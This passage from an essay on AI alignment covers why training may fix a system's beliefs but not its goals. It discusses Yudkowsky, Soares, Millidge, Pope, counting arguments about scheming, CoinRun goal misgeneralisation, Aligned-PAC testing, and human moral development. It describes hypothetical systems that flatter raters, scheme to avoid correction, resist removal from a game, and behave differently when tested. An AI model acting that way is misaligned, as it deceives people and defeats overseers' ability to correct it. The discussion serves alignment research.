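Taylor's most persuasive argument is that a goal has to be stated in some ontology, a scheme of what exists, and learning changes that ontology. If the new ontology only adds detail, translating the goal is easy. The shopper could learn that hens are made of cells and still care about them. Taylor thinks many real changes do more than add detail. Einstein's physics altered Newton's concepts, and somebody who valued free will might not know what to value after learning neuroscience. Translating the goal then requires stretching the old concepts to fit, and Taylor argues that choosing the best way to stretch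 them is itself partly a matter of preference. Wentworth's ghosts are an extreme case, because the better ontology contains nothing that corresponds to them.

Taylor knows of no satisfactory solution, but one critic pointed out that this is weak evidence that none exists. People often revise their picture of the world and usually keep most of what they care about. It is also unclear how much values change. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost inseparable, and a commenter suggested 60 degrees, but Taylor admits that it is unclear what the number measures.

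Obliqueness makes it less likely that developers can separate values from capability in training. If a developer picks out entry 418,207 as what the shopper cares about, and then trains the system until it has better concepts, that entry may have split in two or disappeared. Somebody has to find the right entry again after each large change in the world model, and if the entry has split, the shopper may have no opinion about which new concept she meant. But obliqueness does not mean that a more intelligent system will drift towards human values. Taylor expects the values of intelligent agents to differ, and accepts that something like an agent devoted to paperclips seems possible.

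## Why training may correct beliefs and leave goals wrong

A system can have every concept that a person's values refer to and still pursue something else. Training also has to make those concepts guide what the system does, and some researchers argue that training is far better at correcting a system's beliefs than its goals. If they are right, the inductive biases that make a system capable are not enough to make it adopt human values, and this matters most in unfamiliar situations.

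In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that training gives feedback on false beliefs but can miss wrong goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so "reality hits back". The errors raise the loss, the score that training tries to reduce, and training adjusts the network until the errors shrink. But a system's goal can agree with the loss on every training case and still depart from what the developers intended in other situations. No training case exposes the difference, so training doesn't correct the goal. Yudkowsky concludes that once capabilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than alignment does.

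Soares made a similar case in a 2022 essay, comparing general ability to an attractor well, a low point that a ball rolls into from many directions. Many tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and useful planning, so training on almost any of them moves a system towards general ability. But the system's goals are "a free parameter" in this well, and Soares sees no comparable well that would draw them towards what the developers want.

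### Why ability is the easier target

Training that goes wrong can still make a model more capable, but there is no similar margin for error in teaching it values. Suppose developers mean to train a model on weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by accident. The model will be bad at reciting the weather, but it will still become more capable because it will learn a language and many facts. Even a model that cheats on its mathematics problems has to learn something to fool a good checker. Predicting Wikipedia also requires knowing that some people care about hens, but a model that knows this and cares only about cheap eggs can predict the text equally well.

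Even in the situations that training covers, a system with good values may also not behave in the way that scores best. Raters may prefer agreement to sincerity, in which case a sincere system loses points. Even with perfect grading, a system with something like human empathy, set to solve ten million calculus problems, might spend a little effort wondering whether this was the best use of its time. A system that cared only about calculus would put that effort into the problems and score slightly higher, so training would favour it.

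This second effect could be tiny, and a caring system might decide that doing the calculus well is the most helpful thing it can do. But developers don't know exactly how a system with good values would behave in their training environment, so they could select against such a system without noticing.

### What 10,000 labels teach

Yudkowsky claims that people who rate a system's behaviour make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings predicts the errors too.

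Suppose people label 10,000 actions as good or bad, and a learner considers whether the labels track the intended value or rater approval. Both hypotheses predict the same label for 9,900 actions. The other 100 are actions like flattering answers, which raters approve of and label good even though they go against the intended value. The learner assumes each label has a 5% chance of being an accidental error.

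The 9,900 shared cases have no effect on the odds. Each of the other 100 labels has a probability of 0.95 if the labels track approval and 0.05 if they track the intended value, which is a ratio of 19. Together they favour approval by

100 × log₂ 19 ≈ 100 × 4.25 = 425 bits.

A simplicity bias could cancel the labels' evidence for approval only if the intended value were about 425 bits shorter to describe than approval, or about 382 bits shorter if five of the 100 labels were slips in the other direction. By the earlier estimate, with a good world model, specifying either one might take only 20 bits. Five labels would be enough to cancel even a 20-bit advantage for the intended value.

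Wentworth hopes that training data might be good enough to point towards human values but too poor to reveal the raters' errors. The calculation also shows when this could work. With only 400 labels, about four would fall on the disputed actions, and they would favour approval by 17 bits, slightly less than the head start. An unrelated rule that got half of the labels wrong would be 850 bits behind. So some amounts of data would work here, but beyond about 470 labels, each further label of the same quality makes the result worse. Even this limited success depends on the head start that the example gives the intended value over approval, and nobody has shown that real values have one.

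Developers could instead correct the labels. Relabelling half of the disputed cases would cancel the evidence for approval, and relabelling all of them would produce 425 bits of evidence for the intended value. But it is hard to find 100 mistakes among 10,000 labels when the people checking are likely to share the raters' tastes. They would do better if they already suspected a particular error, such as a weakness for flattery, and searched for it.

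Real networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners choosing between two hypotheses, and a network could represent both approval and the intended value. Training would still give more reward to behaviour that follows approval on those 100 actions.

### A wrong logarithm and a taste for dependence

Capable systems can also correct their own mistakes after training, without developers adjusting their parameters. Suppose that, by coincidence, nearly all the logarithm problems in a model's training data have answers that start with 2. The model learns a sound general method for calculating logarithms, but also a habit of making the first digit 2. Later it uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the program gives absurd results. Because the model's goal is a working program, it traces the mistake to the habit and stops relying on it.

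Suppose developers try to teach a model kindness, but raters give it higher scores when it makes them rely on it. The model learns to value both seeming kind and making people psychologically dependent. When it later notices that it values dependence, its response depends on what else it wants. It might reject that value, give up kindness instead, or blend the two into something new. Unlike in the bridge example, nothing goes wrong from the model's point of view, because it is getting what it wants.

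People treat their own inherited traits in a similar way. A surge of adrenaline helped their ancestors escape from tigers but is a nuisance in a mathematics exam, so people who want to pass try to stay calm. But as Soares's example of contraceptives showed, they don't try to realign their desires with reproduction.

The contrast applies only to final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake. Many other goals are conclusions about how to achieve something else, and they can be mistaken just as other beliefs can. If a shopping program's final goal is to buy whatever the woman values, and it wrongly believes that she values low prices, it can discover its mistake by asking her, and it would correct it for the same reason it would correct a wrong logarithm. Developers might therefore not need to teach a system every detail of human values if they could give it one final goal that refers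 to those values.

This is the most promising way around the asymmetry, but developers would still have to give the system that one goal accurately enough for it to override the others. A program whose goal was the woman's approval would ask her the same questions, but it might also mislabel the cheap eggs as free-range.

### Judging outcomes and producing them

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues for the opposite asymmetry. He starts from a suggestion, made in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy. He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so a system's grasp of values should extend further than its ability to act.

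Millidge takes some of his evidence from engineering, where a reward model is often a small addition to a language model, sometimes a single layer, and developers rarely put much effort into training it. He thinks this is enough because the language model has already learned about values from human writing. This is good evidence that a network's concepts are easy to use, but it doesn't show that the ratings teach the reward model the right concept, since 100 wrong labels can teach a single layer the wrong concept as easily as they can a large network.

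Millidge also points out that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A proof checker can apply fixed rules, but nobody has such rules for judging whether an outcome is good. Judging a plan is harder than judging an outcome, because it requires predicting what the plan will do. Yudkowsky argues that people can't make that prediction for a powerful system's plans, which may rely on facts that only the system knows. Millidge's claim is more convincing for a situation that someone has described fully and honestly.

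Millidge's comparisons with people have a similar limit. He thinks adults rarely get into trouble by mistaking a bad situation for a good one, and more often don't know what they want or can't achieve it. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it, but they can know this without learning somebody else's values, which an AI system must do.

He also argues that uncertainty is less of a problem for values. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, whereas a system that is unsure how the world works still has to act. This caution helps if the system is unsure about the cases it would get wrong. The learner with 10,000 labels is not unsure about those cases, because it has overwhelming evidence in favour of approval.

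Even rare errors matter if a policy searches for them. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its top score to one bad plan in every thousand plans. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. A policy that examines 1,000 random plans will come across at least one with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

and one that examines 10,000 will almost certainly do so. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases. Millidge acknowledges this danger, especially when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model and nothing restrains its search. He adds that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts without explicit planning.

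Much of the disagreement arises because Millidge's evidence mostly concerns representing and identifying values, while the asymmetry argument concerns adopting them. Millidge's evidence supports optimism about the first two. Soares wrote in 2022 that if GPT could learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions, this would be little evidence about how hard alignment is.

### Natural selection as a precedent

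Soares's main example is again human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that increased inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an individual's success in passing on genes, including through relatives. But people who understand fitness don't pursue it for its own sake. Soares expects AI systems to go through a similar change, the "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend far beyond their training but their alignment does not.

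He imagines a team that trains systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue objectives stated in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The team also trains them out of wishful thinking. After the sharp left turn, the training against wishful thinking still works, because wishful thinking gets in the way of almost any goal. The training to accept removal fails, because a system that has been removed can't pursue its goal.

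Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the human leap to the growth of culture. Other animals learn a great deal but lose most of it when they die. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the genes. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers have no unused resource of this size, since they already put their computing power directly into training large models.

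Pope also denies that people are an example of a goal that failed to generalise. Modern people's brains have been learning from modern conditions since birth, so they resemble a new training run more than a system trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a new one. He argues that to repeat evolution's result, developers would have to build a learner whose own reward ignored human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than they used to create it, and leave it unsupervised.

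Pope still thinks progress could be very fast if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data. But he compares eight alignment techniques with eleven advances in capability and expects no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. For example, the settings for training on human feedback might not work well with a new architecture, and engineers would then adjust them.

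In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that understanding the cause of one event does not make it useless as evidence about others. If it did, people would have to give up most arguments from precedent. Other critics point out that many animals pass on information outside their genes, for instance by teaching their young or leaving them structures, as beavers do with dams, so it would be surprising if evolution had missed a huge gain from this. They also doubt that Pope's list is much evidence about larger changes, because it pairs fairly weak alignment techniques with fairly small advances.

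Pope's account greatly weakens the case for expecting a sudden jump, but it does less to weaken the case for an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. A person can learn about genetic fitness within one lifetime, or one "training run", without becoming more interested in it. However, nobody's brain received rewards for fitness itself, only for things like food and sex, and people do value those. Developers can reward the behaviour they want more directly, so the quality of their rewards matters more than the precedent of evolution. The examples of the logarithm and the 10,000 labels don't depend on evolution.

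The sharp left turn is also hard to test in advance. Soares admits that people have already seen most of the early evidence he would expect. He says he could change his mind if he gained a better technical understanding of intelligence or saw systems pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, but he can't specify the thresholds.

### Counting the possible goals

A separate argument for pessimism is based on counting goals. Carlsmith uses a version of it in a report on scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. Only a fairly narrow range of goals would lead an honest system to score well. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well would help it avoid correction. So there are "more" schemers than honest systems that score well, and, other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

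Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

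which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on most other problems, but the network learned to add. Bad solutions were not out of reach, either. In other experiments, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to such networks and reached one that was 98.5% accurate on new data.

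Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat all possibilities as equally likely. Some of their critics agree but propose counting programs instead of functions. Among programs of 100 bits, a goal that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 90 free, so 2^90 programs have that goal. A goal that takes 30 bits leaves 70 free, so 2^70 programs have it. The shorter goal has about a million times as many programs, as we would expect from a simplicity bias. This way of counting is compatible with networks learning to add.

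Training can still favour the wrong goals. Among 100-bit programs, about 2^70 implement a given 30-bit goal and about 2^90 implement a given 10-bit goal, so a million (about 2^20) 30-bit goals have about as many programs between them as one 10-bit goal. If the intended goal takes 30 bits, and a million others of the same length fit the training data equally well, the intended goal has about a one-in-a-million chance of being learned.

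The argument depends on whether other goals fit the training data equally well. In the arithmetic case, the 992 examples rule out nearly every simple rule except addition. Varied training should rule out many simple but wrong goals in the same way. But it can't rule out a schemer's goals, because a skilled schemer gives the right answers whatever it wants. Belrose and Pope answer that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. A commenter replied that a powerful general system must already be capable of deception and long-term planning. That is true, but the dispute is about whether training makes the system inclined to scheme.

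They also doubt that networks have a separate place where a goal could be swapped for another. They think a goal is mostly a way of describing a pattern of behaviour. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect a larger search to produce absurd plans, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, but not plans to blackmail the administrators. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

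This view does little to reduce the concern about the 10,000 labels. If a system's goals can be predicted from the behaviour that training encourages, and training encourages flattery, then the system will flatter people even without a hidden goal. The calculation also doesn't depend on the number of wrong goals, since it compares only two goals and favours the wrong one because it fits the data better.

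*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. Picking a line "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the method, and the same is true of picking an AI system's goals at random.

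One critic replied that goals friendly to people would be rare under almost any method that did not build them in. The essay's author answered that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet natural selection has produced legs repeatedly. In the author's view, counting possible outcomes gives some evidence, but that evidence is weaker the less the counting resembles how developers train systems.

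### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have seen a learned goal go wrong in a small system. Langosco and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Researchers now call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

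CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, just as both egg rules fitted every receipt. Randomising the coin's position in a couple of percent of the levels fixed the problem. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant pointed out that the agent could instead have learned a strange rule that fitted the new levels and failed elsewhere. It learned to seek the coin, which was probably simpler.

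The remedy worked because the cases that separated the two goals were rewarded correctly. At the 5% error rate from the labelling example, 200 such levels out of 10,000 would provide about 850 bits of evidence in favour of the coin. When the labels are mistaken, the cases that separate the two goals favour the wrong one. Varied training data therefore resolves an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun, but it doesn't correct a systematic error by the raters.

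CoinRun is also a poor guide to systems that know they are in training, because its agent had no concept of a developer to please and its mistake was easy to see. Later research has turned to language models, which can generalise from training in surprising ways. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on bad examples from one narrow domain starts to behave badly in many others.

Training on good examples doesn't always generalize as widely. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests alignment midtraining, which gives a model extra training on documents meant to make it better aligned, and compares it with training on misaligned documents. The choice of documents affected scores on tests close to the training material, but the effect shrank on tests further away. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the two kinds of training led to similar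 scores.

The result supports the worry that lessons about values may not carry over to new situations. But the bad lessons didn't carry over either, so the result is not evidence that models drift towards bad goals. OpenAI calls the findings early negative results and is still hopeful about other forms of the method.

### Generalising from some requirements to others

If training can leave goals wrong in cases it doesn't cover, developers need a way to measure how far good behaviour extends. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes one called Aligned-PAC learning. PAC, or "probably approximately correct", learning is a standard framework for working out how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples of the same kind. Aligned-PAC also addresses whether a system that meets some of its developers' requirements will meet others it has not seen.

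Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use driving to show why a single score isn't enough. Suppose developers train two models to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving slightly better than model B, with a loss 0.001 lower, but in emergencies, which make up one case in 100,000, its loss is 5 higher. (These figures are illustrative.) Model A's extra loss in emergencies raises its average loss by only 0.00005, so it gets the better score even though it is far more dangerous.

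Their solution is to replace the single score with many requirements. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations in which it applies, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. A system h should make the following probability as small as possible:

P over (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T of [ average of ℓ(h, x) for x drawn from D > τ ].

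This is the chance that h violates a randomly chosen requirement. Once h meets a requirement's threshold, doing better on it doesn't lower that chance, so smooth driving on an empty road can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. For the egg buyer, one requirement might apply only to weeks when free-range eggs cost more, and allow at most 2% of purchases to be wrong. T could give those weeks plenty of weight even if they were rare in real life.

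To measure whether success carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a score that also reflects how badly a system fails. Let r_t(h) be the average loss of h on requirement t. For any distribution Q of requirements, the risk is

R(h; Q) = average over t drawn from Q of [ max(r_t(h) − τ_t, 0) ]².

The misalignment gap is then

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train),

where T_train gives equal weight to each training requirement. A large positive gap means that success in training overstates how well the system meets the developers' requirements in general. A small gap isn't enough by itself, since a system that fails equally everywhere has no gap at all.

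Suppose a shopping program meets every requirement from its training but fails one in five requirements in general. On each one it fails, its average loss is 0.6, and the threshold is 0.1. Each failure contributes (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The training risk is 0, so the gap is also 0.05.

Developers can't calculate the gap exactly, but they can estimate it from fresh samples. For losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees an estimate within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if they test

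N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, with k = 1/ε examples each,

rounding both numbers up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 8 × ln(80) / 0.01, or 3,506 requirements, with 10 examples each. The developers also have to make 3,506 random draws from the training requirements and test each with 10 new examples, which brings the total to 70,120 examples.

With 3,506 requirements, sampling error shifts each of the two estimated risks by at most about 0.025, with high probability. Using only 10 examples per requirement can add up to 1/(4 × 10) = 0.025 more error, because the squared score counts unlucky samples as failures without offsetting them with lucky ones. Each estimated risk is then within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between the two is within 0.1 of its true value.

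An error of 0.1 is twice the gap of the shopping program that badly fails a fifth of its requirements, so the test might not detect the problem. With ε = 0.02, Theorem 1 calls for about 88,000 fresh requirements and 50 examples each. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that needs far fewer examples, but they prove that, in the worst case, the number of fresh requirements must grow in proportion to 1/ε².

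Their pass-or-fail test needs much less data. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples each, a system that violates more than 10% of requirements by a margin of more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The shopping program would have less than a 0.3% chance. But a good system might also fail through bad luck if it only just meets a threshold.

Both tests apply to a finished system. If developers use the results to change it, they need new requirements to test it again. The guarantees also assume that a system behaves the same way during the test as in use, but a schemer would not.

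Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest repeatedly giving more weight to the requirements that a system fails and training a new model with the new weights. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. They prove that it meets every training requirement on average, provided that some single model could meet them all by a margin and that each round of training is nearly as good as possible. With 100 requirements, an effective margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires training about 24,000 models.

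Meeting the training requirements doesn't guarantee meeting unseen ones, and the paper leaves open what would connect the two. If developers choose from a limited set of possible systems and can measure each average loss exactly, Wilson's guarantee for ordinary learning carries over, with requirements in place of examples. For systems that compress to 10,000 bits, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, developers would need about 347,000 training requirements, and large language models are likely to need many more bits. A preference for simple solutions might reduce the number in practice, as it does in ordinary learning. That would help with values only if the simplest way to meet the written requirements also met the ones people forgot.

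Someone also has to choose the family of requirements and decide how much each one counts. A thousand near-copies of one requirement add little, and a value that nobody includes has no effect on the scores. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI system propose requirements and search for missing ones, though it might have the same blind spots as the system being tested. If the people who write the requirements share the raters' weakness for flattery, a flattering system will meet the unseen requirements as easily as the seen ones, and the measured gap between the two will be zero.

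## How people acquire human values

People are the only general learners we know of that end up with human values, so their development is the best evidence we have on what such a learner needs. Within a few years, most children know a good deal about right and wrong and care about it. They also acquire the normative assumptions that people use to judge whether someone's action reflects what they want or is a mistake. Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, starts from this suggestion to develop a theory of moral judgement. If Darwin was right, learning human values requires social instincts as well as intelligence, but "social instincts" could mean detailed moral rules, particular feelings or just a few simple rewards.

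### The case for an innate moral grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar from scratch, so part of it must be innate. Mikhail and others apply this "argument from the poverty of the stimulus" to morality. They use puzzles such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may flip a switch to send the train down a side track where it will kill one person. Far fewer think the bystander may push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train, though this also saves five people and kills one.

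*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) explains such judgements by how people mentally represent an action. It uses "act trees", diagrams that show how the parts of an action depend on one another. In the footbridge case, the train hitting the man is a step towards saving the five. In the switch case, the death is on a side branch of the tree, because the plan would still work if the side track were empty. A principle that treats harm as a means more strictly than harm as a side effect therefore gives different answers in the two cases.

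In three experiments, Mikhail and colleagues asked 125 adults whether various actions were permissible. Men and women largely agreed, and their judgements fitted the act trees. But the participants gave widely varying reasons and consistently failed to state the principles their judgements followed. The researchers infer that adults don't teach these principles explicitly, and propose that they develop from an innate faculty.

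Some moral distinctions appear early. *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* describes three experiments with 207 preschoolers, aged 3 to 5, and 28 adults. A large majority of the children favoured hurting one person to save five, but not hurting five to save one. Most accepted the harm only if the person intervening did not have to touch the victim.

However, people learn many things that nobody can state. Few English speakers could explain why "big red ball" sounds right and "red big ball" sounds wrong. Language models have learned grammar without an innate grammar, though from far more words than a child ever hears. Three-year-olds have also had plenty of time to learn from parents who object to hitting. Pooled results from 101 experiments, with 24,058 participants, show that people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, but the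 size of the difference depends mainly on whether there is personal contact. The distinction between means and side effect, which children would find hardest to learn, is therefore less robust than the more obvious distinction based on contact.

Mikhail's later theory gives contact a bigger role. It treats a ban on harmful battery as a building block of moral judgement. The ban has just three elements (an act, an intention and a harmful contact), so an innate version could be quite short. Other animals might share it, while exceptions such as consent and self-defence might be uniquely human.

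Sceptics doubt that even this much is innate. In *Is morality innate?*, Prinz (2007) accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but finds the evidence for innateness unpersuasive. In *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) see little evidence that morality closely parallels Chomsky's model of grammar, in which innate principles have settings that vary between languages. But they think children learn some moral rules so easily that the brain must somehow be prepared for them.

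### Learning moral rules from a few examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that ordinary statistical learning can produce these distinctions. They rely on the size principle, which also helps to explain how a child learns that "dog" means dogs and not animals in general. If a child hears the word three times, each time for a dog, this would be quite a coincidence if it applied to every animal. For n examples drawn at random from the cases that a hypothesis h covers,

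P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n,

where |h| is the number of cases. Hypotheses that cover fewer cases therefore gain more support from examples that fit them.

Suppose a child is learning a family rule about muddy boots in the kitchen. The rule may ban only bringing them in, or it may also ban leaving them there when somebody else did. The first rule is act-based, since it forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. Say there are five equally common ways to break the act-based rule and ten to break the broader one, and the child starts out thinking the rules equally likely. Every time the parents complain, somebody has just brought boots in. Each such complaint has a probability of 1/5 under the act-based rule and 1/10 under the broader one, so it doubles the odds in favour of the act-based rule. The child should give that rule a probability of 67% after one complaint, 89% after three and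 97% after five.

The child can reach this conclusion without a built-in preference for act-based rules, because the data here favour one hypothesis, even though no case in them breaks one rule while being allowed by the other. With the egg receipts, both hypotheses predicted the data equally well, so only the prior could separate them.

People can be even quicker than this. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in earlier experiments inferred that a rule was act-based after seeing just one violation, in which somebody caused the outcome intentionally. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have met mostly act-based rules and have formed an "overhypothesis", a general belief about what rules are like, though an innate bias could also explain the result. If a learner's experience already favours act-based rules by 9 to 1, a single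 complaint about boots raises the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

To test this, they taught participants either three act-based rules or three rules that also banned allowing an outcome, and then introduced a new rule. Participants who had learned the broader kind were more likely to think the new rule was broad too. In another study, learning three broad rules changed people's expectations more than learning one. These results show that experience can shift the bias, but not that experience created it, since an innate bias could also change in response to evidence.

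Statistical learning may explain other features of morality too. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue that people can learn parochial rules, which apply only within a group, from evidence that fits them, without having a deep-rooted tribal bias. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, gives a similar account of how people come to believe that anything a system of rules does not forbid is allowed.

The boot example depends on the parents' complaints being a random sample of violations. If the parents complain only when they see boots coming in, whatever the rule is, each complaint has a probability of 1/5 under both hypotheses, so the child can't use it to choose between them. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson et al., 2017) also says that the evidence for the size principle as a general law is far from conclusive. Nativists object that the child in such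 an example already has concepts of agents, intentions, causes and wrongdoing, and a list of possible rules. The calculation then shows that a child could learn the rule this way, but not that real children do.

Both sides are mainly explaining moral knowledge. With or without an innate grammar, a child might work out exactly what the boot rule forbids and still have no wish to follow it, just as someone can learn the offside rule without caring about football. Researchers have investigated what makes people care about moral rules by studying people who apparently don't.

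### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described a 20-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, in early childhood. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both scored normally on tests of general knowledge, verbal reasoning and memory. They had grown up in stable homes with devoted parents, and their siblings were well adjusted. But both stole, lied often and sometimes attacked people, and neither showed remorse.

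Both their moral knowledge and their motivation were poor. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they focused on avoiding punishment, as 10-year-olds typically do. The same team had studied more than 25 people who suffered similar damage as adults. Those patients made bad decisions in daily life, but they still knew social rules, could solve social problems in the laboratory and did not usually steal or attack anyone. Adults can apparently keep their moral knowledge after the damage, while a young child with the same damage may never acquire it. Perhaps caring about other people's reactions helps children learn moral rules, because a child who doesn't mind a parent's anger has less reason to work out what caused it.

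The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) describes a later study of patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. Researchers asked them what they would do in 50 scenarios. Patients with damage from childhood more often approved of selfish acts such as harming an annoying boss, and the earlier the damage, the more often they approved. Patients with damage from adulthood rarely approved, much like healthy people. But those with early damage gave normal answers about choices such as lying to protect others from harm. They seemed to give some weight to other people's welfare, though too little when it conflicted with their own interests.

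These cases show that normal intelligence scores are not enough for moral development, but they do not show that the patients lacked something specifically moral. Both original patients did badly on a planning puzzle. In a card game, they kept choosing decks with large immediate rewards and larger losses later. Their moral problems could have come from a general difficulty in learning from punishment. The evidence also comes from very few people, and a small injury can have wide effects in a developing brain. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant areas may need this part of the brain to develop normally.

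### Knowing and caring in psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested whether psychopathic people also lack moral knowledge. They compared the responses of 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands to 21 dilemmas. Fourteen of the dilemmas involved personal harm, done up close, as in the footbridge case. All three groups endorsed personal harm less often than impersonal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people have normal moral knowledge despite their flat emotions, but don't care about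 it.

Their study was too small to rule out a modest difference. With 14 people in one group and 35 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. This corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which a study with groups of 14 and 35 would miss about 85% of the time.

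A correlation of 0.14 is still small, since it accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. It may be too high, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Some teams found that people with psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while others, like Cima's, found no difference. Marshall and colleagues counted this willingness as a sign of unusual judgement, but it doesn't obviously show a lack of moral knowledge, and some philosophers would call it the right answer.

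Other studies suggest that psychopathic people do have gaps in their knowledge. Children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In one small study described in *Psychopaths and blame*, psychopathic people tended to treat both kinds of rule as if no authority could suspend them. The interpretation of this result is controversial, and Cima and colleagues point out that the scenarios were designed for children. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and may miss a weakness in judging acts that cause distress.

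The wording of the question also matters. Cima's team asked participants what they would do, which is partly a question about motivation. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separates what people would choose from what they consider acceptable, and finds that people with high levels of these traits differ only in their choices. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a more direct test of knowledge, in which researchers asked some American participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of social rules, they should be equally related to both sets of answers. The study suggests that people with more of these traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

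"They know but don't care" is only roughly right about psychopathic people, though they seem to differ from other people much less in moral knowledge than in conduct. Cima's study can't show that psychopathic people of normal intelligence have this gap, because only seven of its psychopathic offenders had IQ scores, which averaged 82. The studies of students and the general public are more useful here, but most measured psychopathic traits by questionnaire and included few people with severe psychopathy. AI models can have a similar gap between what they know about morality and how they tend to act.

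### What the genome can specify

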